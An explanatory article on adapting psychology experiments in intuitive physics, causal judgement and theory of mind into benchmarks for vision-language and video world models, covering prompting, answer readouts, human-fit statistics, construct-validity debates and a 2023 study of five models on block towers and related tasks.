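# Cognitive-science experiments as benchmarks for multimodal AI models

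## How a psychology experiment becomes a test for an AI model

Psychologists use many experiments to study how people understand the everyday world. For example, an infant watches a box stay up with nothing under it, a child says where a character in a story will look for a toy, or an adult looks at a photograph of stacked blocks and judges whether they will fall. AI researchers now give many of these experiments to models that take in images and video. They compare the models' answers with the correct answers, human participants' answers, or both. Most of this work concerns intuitive physics (everyday expectations about how objects move, support, block and hide one another), judgements about causes, and theory of mind (the ability to infer what others see, believe, want or intend).

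In psychology, a paradigm is a standard experimental design, including its stimuli, question, conditions and controls. A paradigm designed for people has to be adapted before it can be used to test a model. Researchers must decide what the model receives, how to word the question, what counts as an answer and how to score it. Some of these decisions can change a result by tens of percentage points.

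### The models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. The general-purpose assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong to this type. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book, describes three parts. A visual encoder cuts the image into small patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers, a "visual token". A language model handles text in a similar form, as tokens that stand for words or pieces of words. A connecting component lets the language model draw on the visual tokens. The language model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

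p(next token | image, question, tokens written so far)

A vision-language model (VLM) of this kind calculates a probability for each possible next token, selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It takes visual tokens only as input and generates only text tokens, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains. A researcher who wants to know what such a model expects to happen in a scene can therefore examine the words it produces and the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens.

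A video world model is instead trained to predict how a scene continues. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides these models by what they predict. Some, such as Nvidia's Cosmos, produce the frames themselves. Others, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, predict a compressed internal description of the video, in numbers, that the network has learned for itself and that leaves out much of the surface detail. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 video world models, including general video generators, models for "physical AI" and predictors for robotics. Each model produced a video from a single starting image.

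### How an experiment differs from a benchmark

An ordinary benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key, scored by the percentage of correct answers. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with cognitive-science experiments, which vary the material for theoretical reasons and compare graded responses across items, conditions and participants.

The variation between items matters most in a controlled experiment, where items come in sets that differ in one respect. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes two videos with the same objects and the same screen. In one of them, a ball rolls behind the screen and never comes out. If a model responds differently to the two videos, the missing ball must be the reason, because nothing else differs. Two items that differ only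 in the one detail that changes the right answer are called a minimal pair. An example from Luo and colleagues is a box that rests a few millimetres before or past the point where it tips off a table.

Such pairs guard against shortcuts, which are cues that let a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. A model that answers "it falls" whenever a box sits near an edge could score well on a loose collection of questions, but it would get only one item in a minimal pair right. Balanced material gives some of the same protection. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) generated towers of two to seven blocks with random sideways offsets. They narrowed the range of offsets for taller towers so that roughly half of the towers at every height would fall, which means the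 rule "tall towers fall" gives no advantage.

Experimenters also add control questions to check whether the model can identify what is in the picture. An earlier study of five models, *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023), first asked for the background colour of a photograph, then for the colours of the blocks from top to bottom, and only then whether the tower was stable. If a model cannot list the blocks, its wrong answers about stability are weak evidence about its understanding of physics. In another task from the same study, which showed two balls and a gate on a white background, the small open model Fuyu always gave the background colour as pink, probably because the prompt mentioned a pink gate. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and have long been replaced, but control questions are still needed.

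The last difference is the human data. An answer key records whether a tower falls or stands, but the 107 people who judged 100 of those photographs were right only 65.6% of the time. Their errors matter too, because most people misjudge some towers and almost nobody misjudges others, and a theory of how people judge stability should predict which are which. Many questions have no answer key, such as how much blame someone deserves for playing a small part in a bad outcome. For these, the only available standard is what people say.

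### From the laboratory to the prompt

The conversion starts with the stimuli. In the simplest case, the model receives the same image file that people saw, but often the stimuli have to be changed. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, gave VLMs six tasks designed for children aged 5 to 12. They resized the images to 512 by 512 pixels and adjusted the wording, because a model receives all at once what a child sees step by step. Many classic experiments on causation show films of a collision, but the 2023 study used only still images, with arrows marking the balls' paths. Reading an arrow is a different task from watching a ball move, and most of the five models could not reliably say in which direction the balls were travelling. A low score on the causal question that followed could therefore have come from misreading the arrows or from poor causal reasoning.

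Researchers then give the model its instructions. In CogGym, a collection of published experiments, Wu and colleagues open every prompt by telling the model that it is a participant in a cognitive science experiment. The original instructions, the stimulus and the question follow. Their software builds both this prompt and the web page for human participants from a single file, which keeps the two versions close. In the 2025 study, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used the same wording for people and models. They showed 100 people the same 120 tower images as the models and asked, "Will the tower fall?", with an explanation of what Yes and No meant. The people were right 63% of the time.

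Identical wording is fair in one sense, but models react to wording in ways that people mostly do not. Before their main test, Tan and colleagues tried a range of prompts on five families of VLM. Richer prompts that helped models with four billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) often hurt smaller ones, and asking the smaller models to reason step by step frequently lowered their accuracy. The team settled on one minimal prompt for all the models, which makes the comparison between them cleaner but means that a given model may not perform at its best.

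Researchers also have to adapt the response format for the model. A slider that a participant drags from "not at all" to "completely" becomes a request for a number from 0 to 100, and a row of pictures becomes a choice among the letters A to D. Researchers commonly ask for the answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields, so that a program can extract it.

Then the researchers repeat the question. A VLM usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so two runs on the same item can give different answers. Wu and colleagues run every item ten times per model. Tan and colleagues run it at least ten times and shuffle the options between runs, which also evens out any preference for the first position. The share of runs that end in each answer gives an answer distribution, which can be compared with the distribution of answers among people. The two are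 only loosely comparable. In CogGym, repeated runs of one model cluster tightly on a single answer where people differ, so for that comparison the team also asked each model to estimate how a group of human participants would respond. This gives a more realistic spread, but it tests the model's estimates of people's answers, which are not quite the same as its own answers.

The final step is parsing, which means extracting a scorable answer from the model's reply. In the 2023 study, the researchers read the open models' replies by hand. They limited some models to very short outputs, eight tokens for Fuyu and one token for many of GPT-4V's ratings, which left no room to reason before answering. Tan and colleagues used a program that corrects small formatting errors. The smallest models they tested could not produce valid JSON and had to reply with a single letter. Every study needs a rule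 for unreadable replies. Leaving them out can inflate a model's score, while counting them as errors makes the score depend partly on the ability to follow a format, not just the ability being tested.

### Three ways to read out an answer

The model's written reply is the measure closest to ordinary use. It works for any vision-language model (VLM), including commercial ones whose internals are hidden, and it lets the model reason before answering.

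A second way to read the model's answer is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the candidate tokens just before it answers. In the 2025 study of block towers, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues took the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No", rescaled them into relative probabilities and counted the larger one as the answer. The written replies agreed with the probabilities. The method needs no parsing, and a single pass yields a graded value, which distinguishes a model that puts 55% on "Yes" from one that puts 99% on it, though both would write the same word.

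Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the first-token probabilities of text-only chat models often failed to match the answers the same models wrote out, partly because a reply may open with "Sure" or with a refusal. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) adds that a reply beginning "A possible answer could be C" can be mistaken for a choice of option A because its first word is "A".

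Asking a vision-language model to reason can greatly lower its measured accuracy if its answer is read before it has done so. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, on 4,241 science questions. Its accuracy was 80.76% when they read its answers directly from the probabilities of the option letters. When they added "Let me think step by step." and still read the letters at the very next token, accuracy fell to 45.48%, and in tests with shuffled options the model picked the first one about 94% of the time. Accuracy returned to 75.24% once the model could write out its reasoning before answering, even with 215 unreadable replies counted as errors, so the model had not lost the knowledge. The drop varied considerably between models and datasets, and on one dataset the added sentence raised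 the score. A low score from this readout is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the prompt calls for a bare letter at that point.

The third readout, prediction error, suits video world models, which produce no text. Garrido and colleagues had V-JEPA process the first part of a video and predict its internal code for the frames that follow. They then measured the distance between that prediction and the code of the actual frames, with a larger distance counting as greater surprise. This mirrors violation of expectation, a paradigm from infant research that compares surprise at a possible event with surprise at a matched impossible one. VLMs that output only text provide no such score, so Garrido and colleagues showed them both videos and asked which one was impossible. The comparison between the two types of model therefore relies on two different tasks.

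Models that generate video could in principle have a prediction error too, but researchers often examine the generated videos instead. Luo and colleagues had two VLMs, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, classify the outcome in each video, and counted the video as correct only if both named the true outcome. This turns the result back into text and adds any mistakes the VLMs make.

### The measures

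Accuracy, the share of correct answers, means little without knowing what guessing would score. Guessing among k equally likely options scores 1/k on average, which is 50% for yes/no questions and 25% for a choice of four pictures. Scores from guessing vary more on small tests, and on 100 yes/no items they fall between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. They also depend on the scoring rule. If a model must get both halves of a minimal pair right, guessing scores 25% on average and always giving the same answer scores zero.

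For graded answers the usual measure is the squared correlation, R², between the model's mean answers and the human means. Write mᵢ for the model's mean answer on item i, hᵢ for the human mean, and m̄ and h̄ for the averages over all items. Then

r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²], and R² = r²

An R² of 1 means a perfect linear relation between the model's answers and people's, and 0 means none. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and colleagues treat each option as a data point and pair the share of runs that chose it with the share of people who did. R² ignores scale, so a model whose ratings stay between 45 and 55 can still score highly against people who use the whole slider. It also ignores sign, so a model that rates everything the wrong way round scores as well as one that rates it the right way; the 2023 study restored the sign for this reason. R² is undefined for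 a model that gives every item the same rating. When there are few items, random answers score above zero on average. In CogGym, they average 0.07 on text experiments, 0.05 on images and 0.03 on video.

How high could R² reasonably go? Human means rest on a limited number of people and contain noise that no model can predict. Split-half reliability estimates how much. The researcher divides the participants at random into two halves, correlates the means of one half with the means of the other, and repeats this many times (100 times in CogGym). Because half a sample is noisier than the whole, the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the result upwards:

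r(full sample) = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.80 between halves becomes 0.89, or 0.79 when squared. In CogGym the squared human reference is 0.95 for image experiments and 0.92 for video, so noise in the human data explains little of a model's shortfall there. This reference describes averages over many people, and a single person follows the average much less closely. For the tower photographs in the 2023 study, a regression of individual judgements on the group mean had an R² of 0.354. The same model R² can therefore look poor compared with the group reference and respectable compared with the individual one.

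Means can agree while the spread of answers does not. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares whole answer distributions. If h(a) is the share of people who choose option a and m(a) the share of model runs that do,

D(h‖m) = Σ h(a) × ln[h(a) / m(a)]

The sum runs over the options. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as the model gives too little weight to options that people choose. Suppose children split 70%, 20% and 10% over three pictures. A model that splits 70%, 10% and 20% has a divergence of 0.07. A model that always picks the first picture has an infinite divergence, because it gives zero to pictures that children choose. Tan and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant, 10⁻¹², to every share, which gives the second model a score of about 7.5. A constant of 10⁻⁶ would give it about 3.3, so large values partly reflect an arbitrary choice. Using ten runs makes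 this worse, because an option that a model picks 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never appearing in them.

Error consistency, κ, asks whether two observers fail on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it for comparing people with image classifiers, and adapted it from a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters. Two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Observers who are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ will agree on some items by luck alone, and κ removes that part:

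expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each right on 65% of a set of yes/no items, their expected agreement is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. If they actually agree on 70% of the items, κ = (0.70 − 0.545) / 0.455, or about 0.34. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ, when accuracies are equal, as the share of responses that one observer would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the same agreement. In this example, that share is about a third. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for image classifiers compared with people.

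κ is hard to interpret when two observers differ in accuracy. If one is right on 65% of items and the other on 95%, they can agree on at most 70% of items. Chance alone would produce 63.5% agreement, so κ cannot exceed 0.18, however similar the two are otherwise. If exactly one observer is perfect, κ is 0; if both are, it is undefined. Klein and colleagues recommend using items that people get right about half the time, which removes the distortion. They also show that κ is noisy. Even with 400 trials, its 95% interval spans about 0.2, which is larger than many published differences between models.

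### Accuracy and human fit

R², Kullback–Leibler divergence and κ all measure human fit, which is how closely a model's pattern of answers across items follows people's, whether or not the answers are correct. The invented example below has six towers, three of which fall. The figures are the percentage of people, or of a model's runs, that answer "it falls".

| Tower | What happens | People | Model A | Model B |
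|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | falls | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | falls | 30 | 100 | 40 |
| 4 | stands | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 5 | stands | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 6 | stands | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Correct, by majority answer | | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| R² with people | | | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Model A makes no mistakes, but its answers have almost no fit with people's because it gets Towers 3 and 4 right and most people get them wrong. Model B is no more accurate than chance, but its answers closely match people's, including their errors. Model A is the better choice for a robot that stacks boxes, while Model B would suit a psychologist who wants a stand-in for human participants.

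Current models show the same split. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models, including recent commercial ones, with ten people at naming 80 black silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the κ that people reach with one another. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. Some of the shortfall may be arithmetic, because unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be, and 80 images are too few to rank individual models with confidence. Still, the four exceptions show that a model can be highly accurate and make human-like errors.

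A model's accuracy and its fit to human responses diverge on items that people find hard or disagree about. Where nearly everyone answers correctly, a model can resemble people only by being right. Eleven of the CogGym experiments came with accuracy figures, and Wu and colleagues had chosen material on which people do well. On those eleven, Gemini 3.1 Pro fitted human responses better where its accuracy was higher relative to people's (r = 0.72).

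Neither measure shows how an observer reached an answer. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which use different methods but always return the same list. Two observers who use the same strategy should make similar errors, but similar errors do not prove that they use the same strategy.

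## The case for borrowing human experiments, and the objections

Researchers compared programs with human thinkers long before vision-language models existed. In the early 1960s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver as both an AI program and a model of how people solve problems, and later tested it in experiments. The current interest in physical, causal and social reasoning follows a list of missing abilities in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016).

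### From missing abilities to a model as participant

When Lake and colleagues wrote their review, deep networks were approaching human performance at recognising objects and playing simple video games. The review distinguished two ways to reach such performance. Pattern recognition finds features that predict a label or a reward. Model-building produces an internal account of how the world works, which a person can use to explain events, imagine how they could have gone differently and plan what to do. Lake and colleagues saw human thought as mainly model-building and the networks of the time as mainly pattern recognition.

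Lake and colleagues named three things that machines lacked. The first was intuitive physics, which infants already show when they expect objects to be solid and to go on existing. The second was intuitive psychology, which lets a child watching an expert play a new video game infer that the character is seeking rewards and avoiding harm, and so which objects are good and which are bad. The third was the ability to learn causal models in general, of which intuitive physics and intuitive psychology are early examples. They focused on early childhood because an ability that infants have is available before they learn anything more complicated, and later learning probably builds on it. They left open whether engineers would have to build such abilities in or whether networks could learn them.

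The review was about how to build machines, but researchers could also use its list to decide what to test, and developmental psychologists already had the tests. *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018) is an early example of AI researchers using them.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, went further and treated a language model as a participant. They reasoned that psychologists have long experience of studying a system whose workings they cannot see. They gave 12 written scenarios from well-known experiments to GPT-3, a text-only model that newer ones have long since replaced. They scored each answer on whether it was correct and on whether a person might have given it, which included both correct answers and common human mistakes. Some scenarios offered only the correct answer and the common wrong one, so any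 choice would have looked human. They added a third option to those scenarios that was neither.

GPT-3 answered six of the 12 scenarios correctly and gave human-like answers to all 12. For instance, it made the common human mistake of judging that a politically active woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is logically impossible.

GPT-3's training text probably included these famous scenarios, and the model answered a logic puzzle correctly but got it wrong when the cards were reordered. Binz and Schulz therefore did not conclude that GPT-3 could pass for a person, and they wrote programs that generated new problems. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance but worse than people, and it showed three of six known human biases. It failed the generated causal task altogether, although it had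 answered all three written scenarios about causes correctly.

### What the experiments offer

Infants and animals cannot explain their answers, so the psychologists who study them have spent decades designing experiments that rule out simpler explanations. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies who drop their favourite toys without any sign of concern. They might not know that unsupported objects fall, or they might just have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed infants puppet shows, which require no hand movements, and the infants looked longer at an object that floated than at one that rested on a surface. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends that AI researchers learn from work on animals, where similar disputes have arisen over claims about thinking.

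Published experiments are also designed to decide between theories. A model could follow human ratings closely across forty scenes and still fail to distinguish the two conditions the experiment was designed to compare. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, using "foundation models" broadly for large pretrained models, including vision-language models. An average over all the items would hide that failure, but a borrowed experiment comes with human responses to each item, so a researcher can check the contrast directly.

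The same designs help researchers find the source of a model's failure. Besides asking control questions, researchers can withhold or supply information, such as a written list of the blocks' positions, and see how the model's answers change.

Finally, some questions have no agreed correct answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues consider it a mistake to score judgements of humour, social appropriateness or moral permissibility against a single fixed label in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025). They recommend comparing a model's answers with the full distribution of human answers.

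### Construct validity

In any psychological test, researchers use answers to infer an ability they can't observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support that inference. Much of the evidence is about people and may not apply to a machine.

Ying and colleagues use the Sally-Anne test as their main example. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child says where Sally will look for it. Psychologists designed the test to find out when children begin to understand that people can hold false beliefs. Some AI researchers have treated it as a measure of theory of mind as a whole, although a 2020 review counted 220 tasks and measures of that ability. A language model may also pass because it is good with language, or because the story and its answer were in its training data.

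Ying and colleagues propose that researchers keep using psychological theory but stop borrowing single tests. Researchers would first define the ability, identify its parts and state how behaviour that depends on each part should change when the experimenter changes something. For theory of mind, the parts include tracking what others know and inferring what they want or intend. Researchers would then design several tasks for each part and check whether scores correlate in models as they do in people. If they do not, a good score on one task is no reason to expect a good score on another. Ying and colleagues accept that human categories of ability may not apply to machines at all, and their proposal offers a way to investigate that objection but does not remove it.

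Converting an experiment can also change what it measures. Shah and colleagues discuss Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a grid of shapes. To test text-only models, researchers replaced each shape with symbols for its attributes. The symbols keep the relations between the cells but remove the need to see the shapes, so a good score is evidence about reasoning but not about vision.

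### Performance and competence

A model can also have an ability but fail the test for it. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a system has, from performance, what it does when it uses that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines have mostly neglected this distinction, and draws three remedies from research on image classifiers that predate today's vision-language models.

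One remedy is to give the machine human limits, such as eyes that blur fine detail. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier label a cat as a dog, which some researchers took as proof that machines see in a completely different way. Elsayed and colleagues required the altered image to fool networks even after it had passed through a simulated retina. The necessary changes then looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the image briefly also classified it as a dog.

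Another way to make the comparison fairer is to give people the same limits as the machine. Some classifiers label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "grey bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels from the same list, the people's choices agreed with the machines' more often than chance would predict.

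A fair comparison between people and neural networks sometimes requires different material for each. One study tested both on recognising objects in small crops of a photograph, using crops chosen to suit people. People's accuracy dropped sharply once the crops shrank to a critical size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. When another team used crops selected for the networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

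*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showed in 2024 that the extra demands of a task can hide what smaller language models can do. The requirement to answer in JSON, which the smallest models in LEVANTE-bench failed to meet, is one such demand. Frank, a developmental psychologist, had argued a year earlier for testing language models in small steps with the methods of developmental psychology.

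The distinction could excuse any failure if used carelessly. Firestone answers that it can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised in a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

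Firestone's example of such a confirmed difference in machines is judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on a set of visual relations. The networks easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Kim and colleagues attributed this to a fundamental limit of feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. A year after Firestone's article, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) revisited visual reasoning tasks and concluded that feedback might not be necessary. The nine networks did fail, but their failure was weak evidence about feedforward networks in general.

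*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Researchers can avoid this by testing people and models on the same items, as Schulze Buschoff and colleagues did with block towers.

### Human samples and labels

A human standard is useful only if the data behind it are reliable. Ying and colleagues checked nine text benchmarks of social, moral and everyday reasoning, which give one correct label per item. They drew 30 items from each and collected 2,685 ratings from 117 people, who answered on sliders from 0 to 100 and also rated their confidence. On average, the ratings agreed with the benchmark's label 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest for simple ethical questions, at 88%, and lowest for a task on whether a remark is supportive, at 45%, where guessing would give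 50%. One item in that task, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is labeled "unsupportive", but people's mean rating was 69.4, where 100 meant definitely supportive.

These figures show that some labels are poor, but not that 30% of them are wrong, because a label can match the majority view even when three people in ten disagree with it. Ying and colleagues also chose benchmarks on subjective matters, so the result is little evidence about labels for physical questions, such as whether a ball will roll off a table. Their sample averages about ten ratings per item, which is enough to identify a bad label but too few to describe a population.

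They make five recommendations:

- Take the standard from people's actual responses, with samples large enough to replicate.
- Compare a model with the distribution of answers across a population, because a majority vote discards minority views.
- Record how strongly each person holds a judgement. In the case of "The Dress", a photograph that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold, the average suggests uncertainty although nearly everyone is sure.
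- Base the tasks on a theory of the ability, as construct validity requires.
- Use richer situations, and keep the ambiguous items that many benchmarks throw out.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the last recommendation carries a risk. People may disagree because a scene is ambiguous or because the question is badly worded, and only the first kind of disagreement is worth reproducing in a model. Collecting human data also takes time and money, and online recruitment platforms introduce sampling biases. Re-running experiments helps to find weak data. Wu and colleagues did this for 15 of the experiments in CogGym, comparing the original responses with those of new participants.

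### The intractability argument

The most sweeping objection is that no feasible amount of learning could reproduce human behaviour. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical proof of this and concludes that AI systems built in the near future can be "at best decoys".

The proof imagines an engineer who can draw as many examples as needed from a source D. Each example pairs a situation s with a human behaviour b. From these, the engineer must find a program A, no longer than a set length K, that satisfies

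Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that count as human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the problem. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and the program has to beat it by only a small margin, ε(n). This margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The method for finding such a program may even fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that. By the theorem, even this task is intractable: the computation needed soon becomes impossibly large as n grows.

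The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast solution to this task would also solve another problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, a source produces strings of bits, each with one extra bit to predict. Either some short program always predicts the extra bit correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the goal is to find out which. Someone with a fast general learning method could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. Success would point to the first case and failure to the second. Since no fast method can solve this problem, no such learning method can exist.

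Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap between the informal claim and the proof. The claim is about human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof allows any data source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources with no connection to people. The same proof would show that no network can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although networks have done so since 2012. The proof establishes only that no method can learn from every possible source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

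A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour exactly. It would also need to account for learning methods' built-in biases, which suit them to some kinds of data, as convolutional networks are suited to natural images. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible.

Guerzhoy's criticism means that the theorem gives no reason to think that human behaviour in particular cannot be learned. Even if the proof were valid, a model could still match people on a few dozen scenes with blocks, because the theorem concerns behaviour across situations in general. A valid proof would still be a reason for caution about generalising from that match to human cognition as a whole. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest make a broader complaint that does not depend on the theorem. They argue that psychology relies too much on tasks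 and effects and too little on theory, that AI researchers tend to mistake their products for theories of the mind, and that combining the two fields could make both problems worse.

### Human errors as a target

People misjudge whether towers will fall, neglect probabilities and hold prejudices, so a perfect copy of human behaviour would include these flaws. Lake and colleagues limited their proposal accordingly, describing AI that ignores human cognition as "perfectly reasonable" and citing a textbook's remark that artificial flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds.

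Ying and colleagues use "human-level" to describe a model's accuracy and "human-like" to describe how closely it matches human behaviour. They accept that copying human errors may be counterproductive in tasks with an objective standard of correctness, such as proving theorems. They think human-likeness is more useful in systems that work alongside people, because people can cooperate more easily with a partner whose behaviour they can predict. They have no general answer to which human biases a model should share.

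The objection therefore applies when researchers treat a match with human responses as a universal target, but not when they score borrowed experiments for accuracy.

### What a pass and a failure license

By 2026 the debate had largely moved from whether to compare models with people to what such comparisons can show. Shah and colleagues divide a comparison into four stages. Researchers first adapt the task, then state how the model's output corresponds to a human measure, compare the model's data with the human data, and finally repeat the comparison with other models or altered versions of the same model.

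They call the second stage a linking hypothesis. A researcher might match a model's written choice to a person's choice, the distance between its internal representations of two objects to how similar people find them, or the length of its written reasoning to the time people take. Each link rests on an assumption. For example, written reasoning can misrepresent what led to the answer, and its length may partly reflect style. Because a model may fit human data well under one link and poorly under another, researchers should always state which link they used when they make a claim about fit.

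A pass shows that the model can produce the right answers, or the human pattern of answers, on this material and in this format. How far it supports a claim about the ability depends on which other explanations the controls have ruled out. A pass on minimal pairs built from new images is therefore stronger evidence than a pass on a famous story. One clean pass is enough to refute the claim that no system of this kind can do the task, but it does not show that the model works as people do. For evidence of that, Shah and colleagues look to the fourth stage and to the model's internals. If, according to a theory, some component or kind of training experience produces the behaviour, removing it should change the behaviour as the theory predicts.

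On its own, a failure shows only that one model, given one prompt and one answer format, did not produce the expected response. To conclude that the model lacks an ability, researchers need evidence that it took in the scene and understood the question, that other wordings and formats do not help, and that people succeed under comparable conditions. Suppose a model correctly lists the blocks in every tower and answers in the required format, but gives the same verdict on both towers in each minimal pair, however the researcher words the question. The best explanation is that its verdicts do not depend on the small offset that decides whether the tower falls. This conclusion applies only to the model tested, so researchers have to repeat the experiment on its successor.

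## One study of five models on physics, causes and motives

Seven years after Lake and colleagues listed abilities that AI lacked, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested five VLMs on them in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*. They used five published experiments, one on intuitive physics, two on causes and two on what other people want or intend. The study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

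The five models are now outdated. GPT-4V, from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic, were among the strongest of their time, while Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2 were open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their scores don't show what models can do in 2026, which the CogGym team measured on far more experiments. The study is still useful for its method and because its experiments come with detailed theories of how people solve them.

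### A ladder of questions

For each experiment, the team asked several questions about the same picture, starting with the easiest. In four experiments, they first asked for the background colour and then usually asked the models to count or list objects. In the block-removal experiment, they started with counting. After these control questions, they asked the question from the original experiment. In three experiments, they also asked for a counterfactual judgement about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

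The human answers came from the original experiments, except those about the block towers, for which the team recruited 107 new participants because the original sample was so small. For most questions, the team used a regression to predict each person's answers, first from a model's answers and then from the participants' average answer. The table gives the R² for the best model on each question, leaving out models whose answers were negatively related to people's.

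| Experiment | Question | Best model, R² | People, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block towers | Will the tower fall? | GPT-4V, 0.066 | 0.354 |
| Block removal | How responsible is this block for the others staying on the table? | GPT-4V, 0.027 | 0.268 |
| Colliding balls | Did ball B go through the gate? | Fuyu, 0.067 | 0.556 |
| Colliding balls | Would it have gone through without ball A? | Fuyu, 0.185 | 0.698 |
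| Astronaut | How exhausting is each terrain? | at most 0.04 | not given |
| Astronaut | How much does the astronaut like each package? | at most 0.11 | not given |
| Help or hinder | What did the blue figure intend? | Otter, 0.038 | 0.858 |
| Help or hinder | Would the red figure have succeeded alone? | Claude 3 Opus, 0.032 | 0.688 |

The human column sets a demanding standard, because the average of many people's answers predicts an individual's answers better than any one person's do. If each answer is a shared component plus independent noise, one person's answers would predict another's with an R² of roughly the square of the figure in the table. That is about 0.13 for the towers, only twice GPT-4V's score, and about 0.74 for the blue figure's intentions, still far above the best model's score.

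### Block towers

Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), working at Facebook, made the tower photographs for *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*. They painted four wooden cubes in different colours and stacked two, three or four of them in front of a white bedsheet. They held a white pole against the top block and then quickly lifted it, which let unstable towers fall on camera. They did this with stable towers too, so the pole didn't reveal which towers would fall. They filmed 493 towers, about half of which fell. Small flaws in the cubes made the outcomes partly random, so even a perfect judge of the pictures would probably make mistakes.

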